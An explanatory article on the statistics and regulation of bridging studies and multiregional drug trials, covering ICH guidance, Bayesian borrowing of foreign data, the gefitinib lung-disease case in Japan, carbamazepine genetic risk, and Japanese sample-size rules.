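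The generalisability probability is the same calculation for a population that differs somewhat from the first. *A Proposal for Post Hoc Subgroup Analysis in Support of Regulatory Submission* (Liu and Chow, 2022) gives the formula, which multiplies z by a factor Δ, the ratio of the two effects divided by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Δ is 0.8 if the effect in the new region is 80% as large and patients vary as much as they do abroad, or if the effect is the same but the standard deviation is 25% larger. A foreign z of 3.5 then becomes 2.8, and the chance of success falls from 94% to 80%. A z of 2.5 becomes 2.0, which has a 52% chance.

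These figures are too optimistic. A trial is more likely to reach significance if luck has exaggerated the effect, so significant results overstate effects on average. Van Zwet, a statistician at Leiden University Medical Center, used more than 40,000 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews to estimate how often an exact repeat of a trial would be significant. If the original trial had p = 0.005 (z of about 2.8), the chance is 50%, compared with 80% from the simple formula. If it had p = 0.05, the chance is below 30%, compared with 50% from the formula.

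Shao and Chow's other two versions allow for uncertainty about the first result. In Liu and Chow's tables, a trial with 50 patients per group and a test statistic of 3.5 has a reproducibility probability of 93% by the simple method, 85% by a Bayesian method, and 31% by the method that uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the effect. So a regulator could use the same foreign trial to argue for waiving the bridging study or for requiring it.

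The method is even harder to apply to a new region because nobody knows Δ beforehand. *Assessing sensitivity and similarity in bridging studies* proposes using a sensitivity index to decide whether a bridging study is needed and how large it should be, but the index depends on how much the two populations differ, which is what the study is meant to measure.

Bridging studies are also usually smaller than the trials they bridge. A study with a quarter of the patients has half the expected z-value. Even if the drug works equally well in both regions, a z-value of 3.5 in the foreign trial corresponds to an expected 1.75 in the bridging study, and the chance of a significant local result is only 42%.

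### Similar or merely significant

Liu, Hsueh and Chen (2002), in *Sample Size Requirements for Evaluation of Bridging Evidence*, object that the reproducibility probability doesn't address similarity. In a 129-patient study like those above, an advantage of 5 mmHg would be significant (z of about 2.6), even though it is little more than a third of the foreign effect.

One way to define similarity between two regions is as equivalence. The regulator sets a limit on how far the drug's effects in the two regions may differ, and the company has to show that the difference is within it. This takes far more patients than showing that the drug works. If two regions of equal size take part in one trial, the overall effect is the average of the two regional effects, and the difference between them has four times the variance of that average. The trial therefore needs at least four times as many patients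 if the limit equals the drug's effect, and at least sixteen times as many if the limit is half that effect.

A separate bridging study needs fewer new patients because the foreign trials have already measured one side of the comparison. Liu and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure by 11 mmHg more than placebo, with a standard deviation of 11. If the foreign trials had 1,000 patients and the limit is half the effect, the bridging study needs 160. Tightening the limit to 30% of the effect raises this to 616, and at 20% it reaches 5,964, mostly because the foreign estimate isn't precise enough. If the company only has to show that the drug isn't much worse in the new region, 110 patients are enough with the limit at half the effect. All these figures assume that only the population differs between the foreign trials and the local one.

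Strict equivalence also seems to be more than ICH wants, since ICH doesn't require the same effect size in both regions. An older method, proposed by the statistician Weichung Shih in 2001, checks whether the local result falls within previous experience. Chien (2009), in *Design and Evaluation of Bridging Studies with Genetic Heterogeneity*, develops a version in which the local result must be about as plausible as the least plausible of the foreign ones. Under its strictest setting, if three foreign trials had z-values of 3, 4 and 5, a local z between 3 and 5 would pass. This is easy to explain, but a small study with the same effect would have a lower z and could fail because of its size. The test is also harder to pass when the foreign trials agree closely.

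### Borrowing strength from abroad

A bridging study large enough to be conclusive on its own would defeat the purpose of bridging, so statisticians have looked for ways to use data from foreign patients to support the local conclusion. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found 218 extrapolation methods, 184 of them Bayesian, in 159 papers. The total includes methods for extrapolating between age groups and between diseases.

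A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible effect size before the new data come in, and then updates it with those data. In a bridging study, the prior can come from the foreign trials.

Two of the statisticians behind the 2007 paper had helped to propose a method in 2002 that used the foreign results without discounting them. Hsiao and colleagues found that the foreign data would "overwhelmingly" dominate the result because the foreign trials are so much larger. In their hypothetical local study, patients improved by only 0.9 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. The method weights each source by its precision, which gives the foreign trials 86% of the weight and the local study 14%. The combined estimate is therefore 12 mmHg, and the analysis concludes with near certainty that the drug works in the new region.

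They mix two priors, one based on the foreign results and one that ignores them. Weight then shifts towards whichever prior better predicted the local result. Even if the prior that ignores the foreign trials starts with only 10% of the weight, the local result of 0.9 mmHg is so far from the foreign one that the foreign prior loses almost all its influence. The probability that the drug works locally is then 68%, below the 80% minimum that Hsiao and colleagues suggest.

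The choice of weights strongly affects the size of the study. In one of their examples, a company plans for a local effect at the lower limit of the foreign confidence interval. It needs less than 1% as many patients as in the foreign trials if it borrows fully, 20% as many if a tenth of the weight is on ignoring the foreign data, and 94% as many if it borrows nothing. Hsiao and colleagues want the regulator to set the weight according to how much the two regions differ. *Bridging across patient subgroups in phase I oncology trials* describes the degree of borrowing as something the company and the local authority negotiate.

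*On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses a real case from China. A global study had found an advantage of 86 units on its endpoint, with a standard error of 20.1, but it included no Chinese patients, and the Chinese regulator required a bridging study. The company planned to enrol 150 patients in the bridging study, which would succeed if the analysis gave at least a 95% probability that the drug worked in Chinese patients.

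The scientific evidence supported giving the foreign data at least half of the prior weight, but the planners had to cut this to 30% to limit the chance of passing an ineffective drug to 20%. At 30%, the study had about an 80% chance of success if the true advantage was 100 units.

For the study to succeed under this design, the Chinese patients would have to show an advantage of about 49 units, a little over half the global figure. Without borrowing foreign data, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 94 units and have about a 54% chance of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 300 patients, so borrowing halves the number needed. But an ordinary test of 150 patients at the 20% level would have almost the same cut-off and the same chance of success as the borrowing design, so in effect the company is using the foreign data to justify a more lenient test.

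The mixture also gives less protection here than in the blood-pressure example, because the local study is less precise. If the Chinese patients had shown no advantage, the weight on the foreign data would have risen from 30% to 56% under Zhang and colleagues' published formulas. The analysis would still have favoured the drug despite the failed local study, with a 78% probability that it worked in China. A result of zero from 150 patients is too uncertain to contradict the global study, and the alternative prior is so vague that it predicts a result near zero even less well than the foreign data do.

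The stated weight can also be misleading because a change in it can be offset by discounting the foreign data. Zhang and colleagues show that the planners could have given the foreign data 50% of the weight and discounted them to 18.5% of their full strength, or 70% of the weight and discounted them to 14.4%, with practically the same cut-off, error rate and chance of success. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking what local result counts as a success than how much weight the foreign data get.

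Whether a 20% error rate is acceptable depends on how likely it is that a drug works abroad but not locally. Zeng, Pan and Lin build this likelihood into the test in *Design and analysis of bridging studies with prior probabilities*. They start from the probability that a drug with no effect in the new region has no effect abroad either. The local study then faces a more lenient test if the foreign result is good and a stricter one if it is poor. In their simulations, they set this probability at 90%, and a study with an 80% chance of success without foreign evidence had about a 90% chance with it.

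At the best setting in those simulations, a good foreign result relaxes the significance level of the local test from 5% to about 21%. The overall error rate stays at 5%, but only as an average over good and poor foreign results. Companies mostly seek approval in a new region after a good result, so the 21% is more relevant to the regulator. If the probability assumed at the start is 70% instead of 90%, the same formula allows only about 8.5%. Regulators are most likely to request a bridging study for drugs they suspect work differently in their own population, and the lower figure is easier to defend for those drugs.

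## Why safety data are harder to carry over than efficacy data

In a bridging study of a blood-pressure drug, every patient's blood pressure is measured, so a hundred or so patients can be enough to show that the drug works. Most patients never have a serious side effect, and a study that small may not include anyone who does. Suppose a drug causes liver damage in 1 patient in 100. Hsiao and colleagues describe a hypothetical successful study with 129 patients. If half were on placebo, about 65 would take the drug, and there is a 52% chance that none of them would have liver damage. The regulator would then have good evidence that the drug works in its population but almost no evidence about its risk of liver damage.

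Foreign trials make up for missing local data less easily on safety than on efficacy. They may have enough patients to measure how often a side effect occurs abroad, but the local study is too small to show whether it is more common at home. Investigators also choose the efficacy endpoint in advance, whereas a side effect may be one that nobody was looking for.

### How many patients it takes to see a harm

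In E5, ICH estimates that detecting serious adverse events "in the 1% range" generally takes about 300 patients. (An adverse event is any harmful event during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.) ICH doesn't derive the figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. If each patient has a 1% chance of the event, the chance of seeing at least one case among 300 patients is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For an event that affects 1 patient in 1,000, that chance is only 26%.

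The same calculation can be reversed to find the highest plausible rate when none of *n* patients taking a drug has the event. At the 95% level, this rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, it is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Patients taking the drug | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event | Upper limit on the rate if nobody has the event |
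|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 48% | 6% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | almost 100% | 78% | 0.2% |

A single heart attack or case of liver disease in a trial doesn't show that the drug caused it, since people also have these without the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug doubles the rate of an event from 1% to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group. The Chinese bridging study that Zhang and colleagues describe was planned to enroll 150 patients in total.

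Even the original trials don't measure rare harms well. ICH's *Population Exposure* (E1, 1995) covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to have been treated before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, ICH takes this as reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3% (the rule of three). ICH does not expect the trials to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. A second country therefore has very little foreign evidence on such events to extrapolate.

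### When ICH suggests a separate safety study

According to E5, safety concerns remain only occasionally after good foreign trials. A company can address them by making its efficacy bridging study large enough to measure common side effects and monitoring it closely so that investigators notice serious ones before too many patients have taken the drug. It can also run a small safety study first to check that serious harm isn't occurring at a high rate.

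If there is no efficacy bridging study, or it is too small or too short, the company may need a separate safety study. ICH gives three situations in which this could happen:

- the foreign data contain an index case, meaning a first case of a serious adverse event;
- there is concern that the foreign region reports adverse events differently;
- the efficacy bridging study produced too little local safety data to extrapolate the rates of common or serious events.

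Most bridging studies are too small to measure the rate of a very rare side effect, so a regulator could nearly always ask for more safety data. In practice it has to decide which harms justify further study, and the most useful guide is an index case, meaning a serious adverse event already seen in the foreign data. But a side effect confined to the new region's population would not appear in that data.

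Differences in reporting are a problem even when the trials are large. ICH warns in E17 that people in some regions may report certain adverse events more or less often for cultural reasons, even when the true rates are the same. Suppose 20% of patients on a drug get headaches, compared with 10% on placebo. If patients in one country report four in five of their headaches and patients in another report two in five, the first country's trial will record headaches in 16% of patients on the drug and 8% on placebo, while the second's will record 8% and 4%. The drug will seem to cause twice as many extra headaches in the first country. But the ratio between drug and placebo is 2 in both countries, so a control group helps a lot, provided that patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug.

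ICH says the protocol should explain how the company will limit the variation, and investigators in every region should collect safety data in the same way and have the same training before they start. Central monitoring can identify hospitals that report unusually few events. If experts need to judge whether an event really occurred, ICH suggests having a single committee do this for all regions. It also suggests translating local-language forms back into the original language to check that they still mean the same thing. These measures help in a new multiregional trial, but they can't correct problems in a foreign trial that has already finished, and they don't apply to the reports that doctors send in once a drug is on sale.

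### Gefitinib and lung disease in Japan

Gefitinib, which AstraZeneca sells as Iressa, is a pill for lung cancer. Japan was the first country to approve it, on 5 July 2002. Within months it was clear that the drug could cause interstitial lung disease, an inflammation or scarring of the lungs that can kill within weeks.

By the time gefitinib was approved, reviewers had seen signs of this in three cases in Japan and four abroad, according to PMDA's *再審査報告書* (2011), the Japanese drug regulator's re-examination report on the drug. One Japanese patient's doctor had attributed the lung symptoms to the cancer because an autopsy found no interstitial lung disease. But the patient had died about two months after the symptoms improved, and the reviewers thought the autopsy could reveal little about what had happened earlier. They concluded that they could not rule out the drug as the cause.

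In *Lessons from gefitinib-induced interstitial lung disease in Japan*, Nishimura, Tada and colleagues (2006) calculate a rate of 2.3% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 6.5%) from three cases among the 133 Japanese trial patients. The first label listed interstitial pneumonia as a serious side effect but gave its frequency as unknown. Nishimura and colleagues also report that gefitinib had worsened lung scarring in mice, and that AstraZeneca knew this before May 2002 but did not tell the health ministry.

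Gefitinib went on sale on 16 July. By 11 October, AstraZeneca had reports of 22 cases of lung damage, 11 of them fatal, among an estimated 7,000 or more patients, according to the emergency safety notice *イレッサ錠250（ゲフィチニブ）による急性肺障害、間質性肺炎について* (2002). Some patients had fallen ill within a week of starting treatment. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare ordered a prominent warning on 15 October. By 25 November the total was 291 cases and 81 deaths, according to the ministry's *ゲフィチニブ（イレッサ錠250）の安全性等に関する検討について* (2002).

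An expert panel that met on 25 December wanted only doctors with enough experience of lung-cancer chemotherapy to use gefitinib, in hospitals that could handle an emergency. It also wanted patients to stay in hospital or under similar supervision for at least the first four weeks, and doctors to be cautious with anyone who already had interstitial lung disease (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *ゲフィチニブ安全性問題検討会における検討の結果について*, 2002).

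The ministry also had AstraZeneca change its planned follow-up study. The company had intended to observe 100 patients with kidney disease, 100 with liver disease and 100 with lung scarring of unknown cause. Instead, it centrally registered patients from 698 hospitals and clinics and followed each patient for eight weeks. Of the 3,322 patients in the analysis, 193 (5.8%) developed interstitial lung disease and 75 died of it. The risk was highest in the first four weeks, which supports the panel's advice. It was also higher in smokers and former smokers, in patients in poor general health, in those who had already had chemotherapy and in those with existing interstitial lung disease.

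The rate of 5.8% is close to the upper end of the confidence interval from the 133 trial patients, so the Japanese data available before approval were compatible with the later result, but also with a rate a tenth as high. The choice of patients also mattered, because those in the main Japanese trial had already had one or two courses of chemotherapy, whereas the ministry approved gefitinib for any inoperable or recurrent case of the most common type of lung cancer.

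A pharmacokinetic bridging study would not have helped. PMDA reports that blood levels just before the next dose averaged 368 ng/mL in 47 patients who developed lung disease and 362 ng/mL in 711 who did not. A separate study found higher exposure in patients whose blood was drawn when the disease appeared, but the illness may have caused this, and nobody could have used the finding to choose a safer dose beforehand.

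### Was the risk really higher in Japan?

Camus, Kudoh and Ebina (2004), in *Interstitial lung disease associated with drug therapy*, give a reported rate of interstitial lung disease of 1.86% among about 39,600 patients in Japan and 0.34% among about 53,150 elsewhere. They suggest, without settling on an explanation, that Japanese patients may be genetically more susceptible, that the disease may be more common in Japan anyway, or that Japanese doctors may be more aware of it and so diagnose it more often.

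Reports of lung injury in patients taking gefitinib depend on awareness. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *ゲフィチニブ服用後の急性肺障害・間質性肺炎等に係る副作用報告の報告例数及び死亡例数* lists 12 reports in September 2002, 110 in October, when the ministry issued its warning, and 169 in November. Sales were also growing, but hardly that fast. At a rate of 5.8%, the first 7,000 patients would eventually have produced about 400 cases. By 11 October AstraZeneca had heard of 22, or about 0.3% of those patients, which is close to the reported rate outside Japan.

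The number of patients was also uncertain. Nishimura and colleagues note that AstraZeneca estimated in January 2005 that 86,800 people in Japan had taken gefitinib, then cut the estimate to 42,000 two months later, which doubled the apparent rate of harm.

Comparing reported cases on both sides gives a ratio of between 5 and 6, and even that could partly reflect differences in awareness. The 5.8% from the Japanese registry and the 0.34% from abroad therefore don't show that the risk was 17 times higher in Japan.

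Trials are a better guide. The two main phase II trials of gefitinib had 425 patients, about 100 of them Japanese. According to *Emerging ethnic differences in lung cancer therapy*, two Japanese patients (2%) developed severe interstitial lung disease and nobody outside Japan did. If the risk had been equal everywhere, there would still have been about a 5% chance that both cases were Japanese, so this is only weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is stronger for erlotinib, a drug that works in the same way. *Which biomarker predicts benefit from EGFR-TKI treatment for patients with lung cancer?* cites possible cases in 4 of 60 patients (6.7%) in a Japanese trial, against 3 of 485 (0.6%) in an international one. It also mentions 4 cases among 69 patients on gefitinib in Taiwan, which suggests that the problem may not be confined to Japan, although with so few patients the true rate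 could be from about 2% to 14%.

Some of the excess in Japan may have little to do with gefitinib. PMDA describes a Japanese study that followed lung-cancer patients on gefitinib or other chemotherapy for 12 weeks. About 4.0% of those on gefitinib developed interstitial lung disease, compared with 2.1% of those on other chemotherapy. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds were 3.2 times as high on gefitinib (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.4). So the drug did cause harm, but even Japanese patients on other treatments developed the disease at a higher rate than doctors abroad were reporting for gefitinib. The risk was probably higher in Japan, but nobody has measured well how much higher.

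The FDA had to decide what the Japanese cases meant for American patients. Its advisers had recommended approval in September 2002, but the agency took three more months to analyse the new data, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves Iressa for Advanced NSCLC Patients*, and approved the drug in May 2003. In Japan, relatives of patients who had died sued AstraZeneca and the government. The Supreme Court first declined to hear appeals over the government's liability. The relatives finally lost in April 2013, when the court upheld rulings that the company's Japanese arm was not liable either, according to The Japan Times' *Top court backs rulings absolving drugmaker's Japan agent over deaths* (2013).

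### Carbamazepine and HLA-B*15:02

In rare cases, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels off and the patient may die. Investigators have traced much of the difference in risk between populations to HLA-B*15:02, a variant of a gene that helps the immune system recognise foreign material. Skerritt and colleagues describe a strong association between the variant and these reactions in Han Chinese people. The variant occurs in 10–15% of people in southern China, Taiwan and some other parts of Asia, in under 1% of people in Japan and Korea, and in at most 0.1% of Caucasians.

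Suppose that 2% of carriers (an illustrative figure) have the reaction and nobody else does. A company that had treated 10,000 Caucasian patients would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one case. A 300-patient safety study in Taiwan, where say 12% of people carry the variant, would have a 51% chance. The drug could easily show no cases in either group and then injure about 240 of every 100,000 patients in Taiwan.

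A genetic test can prevent such reactions if doctors give carriers a different drug. Its value depends on how common the variant is:

| Share of carriers | Reactions per 100,000 untested patients | Patients tested to prevent one reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (southern China, Taiwan) | 240 | about 420 |
| 1% (upper limit for Japan and Korea) | 20 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% (upper limit for Caucasians) | 2 | 50,000 |

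In each population, 50 carriers would have to give up the drug to prevent one reaction. A regulator in Taiwan could reasonably require the test while one in Europe did not.

Carbamazepine also shows the risk of treating East Asia as one population for safety. A large Japanese study would have given Taiwan almost no information about this reaction. Skerritt and colleagues, who favour pooling the region's countries in trials, think such cases are well known because they are so rare. They may be right, but the arithmetic above shows how easily trials could miss others. Their other example is abacavir, an HIV drug that causes a severe allergic reaction in some carriers of a related variant, HLA-B*57:01. The variant is more common in Caucasians, and a genetic test is recommended before treatment.

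### What Japan leaves until after approval

Japan has long accepted that it can't find every harm before approval. According to E1, Japan accepted data from as few as 500 treated patients, instead of the usual 1,500 or so, because it required surveillance once a drug was on sale.

For a drug intended for long-term treatment of a non-fatal disease, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare used to generally expect about 100 or more Japanese patients to have taken it for a year. The ministry's *Amendment to "Basic Principles on Global Clinical Trials (Reference Cases)"* (2021) relaxed this. A company can now use long-term data from patients of all nationalities if a global trial has shown consistent efficacy and no marked difference in safety between Japanese patients and the whole trial population, and if nothing suggests a particular long-term risk in Japan. The ministry sets no minimum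 number of Japanese patients but suggests, for example, keeping the same proportion as in the main trial. If there is a particular concern, the company has to design a study that addresses it, unless the precautions already in use for similar drugs are enough.

Numerically, Japan gave up rather little. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, that rules out a rate above 3%. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients has only a 10% chance of appearing in a group that size. If only 20 of the 100 are Japanese, the limit for Japanese patients rises to 14%, but even 3% is too high to reassure anyone about a fatal side effect. The old rule was better suited to finding fairly common problems that build up over months.

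Japan relies on follow-up after approval to detect uncommon harms. Companies must collect side-effect reports intensively for the first six months, partly by writing to doctors. For some drugs, the ministry also requires the company to register every patient and follow them for a set period. According to Nishimura and colleagues, it does this when few Japanese patients have taken the drug or when it expects a high rate of serious side effects. The first drug subject to this requirement was irinotecan, a cancer drug approved in 1994 after 17% of trial patients had severe diarrhoea and 32% had a severe loss of white blood cells.

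The ministry argued that gefitinib had not met these conditions. Nishimura and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the ministry did require registration for TS-1, another cancer drug. Rates of severe blood disorders in TS-1 trials ranged from 1.6% to 8.5%, similar to gefitinib's 2.3% for lung disease, and TS-1 had been tested in 578 patients, compared with 133 for gefitinib. Masanori Fukushima, one of Nishimura's colleagues, had called for full registration for gefitinib in October 2002. The ministry had received 651 reports of lung damage, 281 of them fatal, by the end of May 2003, and registration began in June.

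Earlier registration would probably have made a large difference. At a rate of 5.8%, about 17 of the first 300 patients would have had the side effect, mostly within a few weeks. The ordinary reporting system had received 18 reports by the end of September, but these came from thousands of patients, so the side effect looked much rarer than it was.

A registry of 3,322 patients has a 96% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm, a higher chance than any ordinary bridging study offers. It can also show which patients are most at risk, so that doctors can avoid giving them the drug. But the patients are already taking an approved drug, and the first of them bear the risk while the company is still counting cases. A registry also has no control group, so it took a separate study to show how much of the lung disease was due to gefitinib. And a registry finds only harms that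 occur during follow-up. Eight weeks was long enough to detect the lung disease, which mostly struck in the first month, but would be too short for a disease that took a year to develop.

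## How a multiregional trial tests every region at once

In a bridging study, a company compares new local results with foreign results that other investigators collected earlier, often where standard care was different. If the two sets of results differ, a difference between the populations is only one possible explanation. A multiregional trial rules out some of the other explanations, because patients in all regions take part at about the same time, under the same protocol, and each region has its own control group.

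A multiregional trial usually has enough patients to show that the drug works overall, but not enough to show it in each region. The regulator then has to decide what to conclude from a regional result that would prove little by itself.

### From a later study to a shared one

In June 2006, ICH explained in its eleventh answer on E5 how a multiregional trial can serve as a bridging study. The trial has to show that the drug is effective in the region concerned, and the company compares the regions to establish that the drug isn't sensitive to ethnic factors. If regulators in different regions want different primary endpoints, the company collects data on every endpoint in every region.

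ICH ranks trial results in a "hierarchy of persuasiveness". The most persuasive result is a significant effect in the whole trial and in each region of interest. The next is a significant effect overall but not in the region of interest, with similar trends or dose-response curves across the regions. In that case, other evidence can help, such as experience with approved drugs of the same class. ICH lets each regulator decide what is persuasive.

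ICH advised companies to enrol enough patients for adequate power in each region of interest, to make the best result likely. Power is the chance that a trial gives a significant result if the drug works as well as expected. Enrolling this many patients is expensive. Suppose a trial has 90% power overall and three regions of equal size, and the drug works equally well in all of them. Each region then has a 46% chance of a significant result, and there is a 10% chance that all three results are significant. Giving each region 90% power would mean tripling the trial's size, and there would still be a 27% chance that at least one region's result was not significant.

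Japan dropped this expectation 15 months later, when its Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare accepted in its 2007 principles that a global trial need not have enough statistical power in Japanese patients alone. The company has to justify treating patients from all the regions as one population, and to design the trial so that the Japanese results are likely to be consistent with the overall ones. If a company instead runs a trial abroad and a smaller copy of it in Japan, and analyses the two separately, the ministry generally regards them as separate trials. The Japanese one should then be a bridging study with enough patients for its own statistical analysis.

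E17 similarly defines the main purpose of a multiregional trial as estimating the effect averaged over all patients in all regions. The company also has to evaluate consistency, which ICH defines as a lack of clinically relevant differences in effect between regions. If it expects major differences, it can leave a region out and study the drug there another way, as E5 describes.

Multiregional trials are now the most common type of pivotal trial (the type on which approval mainly depends) for internationally approved cancer drugs, according to the systematic review *International oncology drug approvals for multiregional or single-country clinical trials*. The review found only five stand-alone, single-country pivotal trials for these drugs since 2010.

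### One protocol for every region

Most of E17's design rules are meant to prevent regional differences caused by how investigators run the trial. ICH wants every region to use the same criteria for diagnosing the disease and admitting patients, and in principle the same dose. A company can use a different dose for one ethnic population if earlier trials clearly showed that the population needs one and the company expects the two doses to have similar effects.

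All the regulators concerned should accept the primary endpoint, and the participating regions should already have some experience with it. Unlike death, a score for pain or quality of life may not mean the same thing everywhere, so ICH wants the company to validate such scales and justify their use in every region before the trial starts. Even a hospital stay can be a poor measure, since doctors in one country may admit patients whom doctors in another would send home.

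When regulators can't agree on a primary endpoint, ICH allows one protocol to specify a different one for each regulator. A company that tests two endpoints normally has to meet a stricter significance level, because it has two chances to succeed by luck. ICH waives this requirement because each regulator bases its decision on only one of the endpoints. Testing two endpoints this way doesn't raise any one regulator's risk of approving an ineffective drug, but it does raise the chance that at least one regulator will approve it.

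The control group should receive the same drug in every region, at the same dose and preferably from the same source. ICH allows a control drug that isn't approved in one of the regions if the protocol justifies the choice, and Japan's health ministry accepts one if foreign guidelines or similar documents show that it is an international standard. Some trials only have to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. If regulators disagree about how much worse is tolerable, ICH advises planning for the strictest limit. The number of patients needed depends on the inverse square of that limit, so a regulator that insists on half the usual limit can make the whole trial four times as large.

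Investigators usually randomise patients separately within each region (stratifying by region) to keep the drug and placebo groups close to the planned ratio in each one. Without this, chance could put 60 of 100 Japanese patients on the drug and 40 on placebo. The main analysis then adjusts for region. ICH regards a patient's region as a stand-in for other factors, often unknown, that may change the drug's effect.

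The single committee that ICH suggests for judging side effects can also judge endpoints such as heart attacks. ICH generally recommends one central laboratory too, or at least a check beforehand that different laboratories get the same results. The company should agree on a single primary analysis with all the regulators before the trial begins. If the regulators have good reasons to want different analyses, the protocol has to describe each one. This prevents the company from choosing an analysis after seeing which one favours the drug.

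If the company standardises a trial by training the doctors and supplying equipment that ordinary clinics in the region lack, the results may not apply to patients in those clinics. ICH tells companies to consider this but doesn't say how much standardisation is too much.

### Dividing the patients among the regions

ICH describes five ways of allocating patients and considers none of them best for every trial:

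| Method | Patients in each region | ICH's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional allocation | In proportion to the region's size and how common the disease is | Some regions may have too few patients, and others may dominate |
| Equal allocation | The same number everywhere | Recruitment may be too slow |
| Preservation of effect | Enough to preserve a chosen fraction of the overall effect | Impractical if many regions require it |
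| Local significance | Enough for a significant result in that region alone | The trial may become too large to run |
| Fixed minimum | At least a set number | Arbitrary unless there is a scientific reason for the number |

Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients from four regions. The regions have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the people with the disease, and can recruit patients at rates proportional to those shares. With proportional allocation, every region finishes at the same time, say after a year, but the smallest has only 50 patients. With equal allocation, each region needs 250 patients, which takes the largest region six months and the smallest five years.

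ICH recommends a balance between proportional and equal allocation. The company can start with proportional allocation and reduce the largest imbalances, or start with equal allocation and adjust it to what each region can recruit. No region should dominate the trial, although one region's dominance may be unavoidable for a rare disease or an outbreak.

ICH objects to requiring a statistically significant result in each region because this calls into question the point of running a multiregional trial. If four regions each need as many patients as an ordinary trial, the company might as well run four separate trials. E17 is a considerable change from 2006, when ICH advised companies to aim for roughly this standard in every region of interest.

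Fixed minimums are easy to administer, but the number of patients needed varies by drug. A hundred may be plenty for a blood-pressure drug but far too few for one that prevents strokes. ICH accepts a minimum that has a scientific reason, such as estimating the region's result with reasonable precision. *Basic Considerations for Data Pooling Strategy in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCTs)* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes reserving 10–20% of a trial for Chinese patients as convenient but possibly too subjective. It also warns that a large Chinese quota can delay the whole trial, while a small one may not satisfy the Chinese regulator.

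### Pooling regions

A company can reduce this conflict by pooling regions, which means treating several as one when it allocates patients and checks consistency. ICH gives the example of Canada and the United States, where medical practice and the use of other medicines are similar. The company can also pool similar patients from different regions, such as Hispanic people in North and South America or people with the same gene variant. It has to choose the pools in advance and justify them by factors known to affect the response to the drug. Otherwise, it could try different combinations until it found one that hid a country's disappointing results.

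Song and colleagues recommend looking first for effect modifiers, which are characteristics that change how well the drug works. If body weight is one, light patients from all over the world can help show how the drug works in a country where most people are light. Song and colleagues consider effect modifiers extremely hard to identify, and a company that can't find any can pool patients by geography instead. Song and colleagues report that China is inclined to pool with the rest of East Asia but not with Asia as a whole. Reviewers then look at the whole trial, the pooled group and the Chinese patients, in that order. Pooling reduces the number of local patients a company needs, but Song and colleagues still want companies to avoid having too few Chinese patients in the pool.

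Multiregional trials that include Japan often already have the other countries needed for an East Asian pool. According to PMDA's *Regulatory Science Activity Report (FY 2023)*, about 70% of these trials also include other East Asian countries. In trials with both East and South-East Asian countries, about 32% of patients were Asian.

Pooling countries works only if they are alike in ways that matter for the outcome being studied. East Asian countries may be similar enough to pool for efficacy but not for safety, as with carbamazepine. Song and colleagues accept that a trial may need different pools for efficacy and safety.

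### Method 1: keeping half the effect

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare suggested two methods in 2007 for deciding how many Japanese patients a global trial needs. It offered them as examples, but most later work builds on them. Method 1, a case of preserving the effect, calls for enough Japanese patients to give at least an 80% probability that the effect among them exceeds a fraction π of the overall effect. The ministry generally recommends a π of 0.5 or more. With a π of 0.5, if the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg more than placebo in the whole trial, it should lower it by over 5 mmHg more than placebo in the Japanese patients.

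The required share of Japanese patients, *f*, can be worked out by assuming that the drug has the same true effect, *d*, everywhere:

- The overall estimate has some standard error σ, so its variance is σ². The Japanese estimate uses only a share *f* of the patients, so its variance is σ²/*f*.
- The Japanese patients are also part of the whole trial, so the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. Their covariance is σ², as Qing, Ren and Xu (2024), in *Regional consistency evaluation and sample size calculation under two MRCTs*, note.
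- Subtract π times the overall estimate from the Japanese estimate. The Japanese result passes if the difference is above zero. The difference has a mean of (1 − π)*d* and a variance of σ²(1/*f* − 2π + π²).
- The company chooses the size of the trial so that *d*/σ equals z_α + z_β. For a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, z_α is 1.96. For 90% power, z_β is 1.28.

The mean divided by the standard deviation must be at least 0.84, because a normal variable has an 80% chance of being above zero when its mean is 0.84 standard deviations above zero. This gives the condition

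(1 − π)(z_α + z_β) / √(1/*f* − 2π + π²) ≥ 0.84.

With π at 0.5, Japan needs about 22% of the patients if the trial has 90% power, and about 28% if it has 80%. The lower-powered trial is smaller, so a given share of it contains fewer patients. With π at 0.75, the share rises to 54% even at 90% power.

These figures count all trials, including those that fail overall, but regulators look at consistency only after a trial has succeeded. Qing and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of consistency given a significant overall result. By their formula, the shares fall to about 20% at 90% power and 23% at 80%. The ministry gives about 20% for a trial with a few hundred patients.

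The ministry warns that reducing the Japanese sample means increasing the total, and vice versa. By the formula above, this holds for the Japanese share of the sample but not for the number of Japanese patients. A 400-patient trial with 90% power needs 90 Japanese patients. Doubling the total to 800 cuts the Japanese share to 12% but raises the number of Japanese patients to 98.

The arithmetic also explains why ICH thinks few regions can insist on this criterion. If each region needs 22% of the patients, four regions would take up nearly 90%, leaving too few for a fifth.

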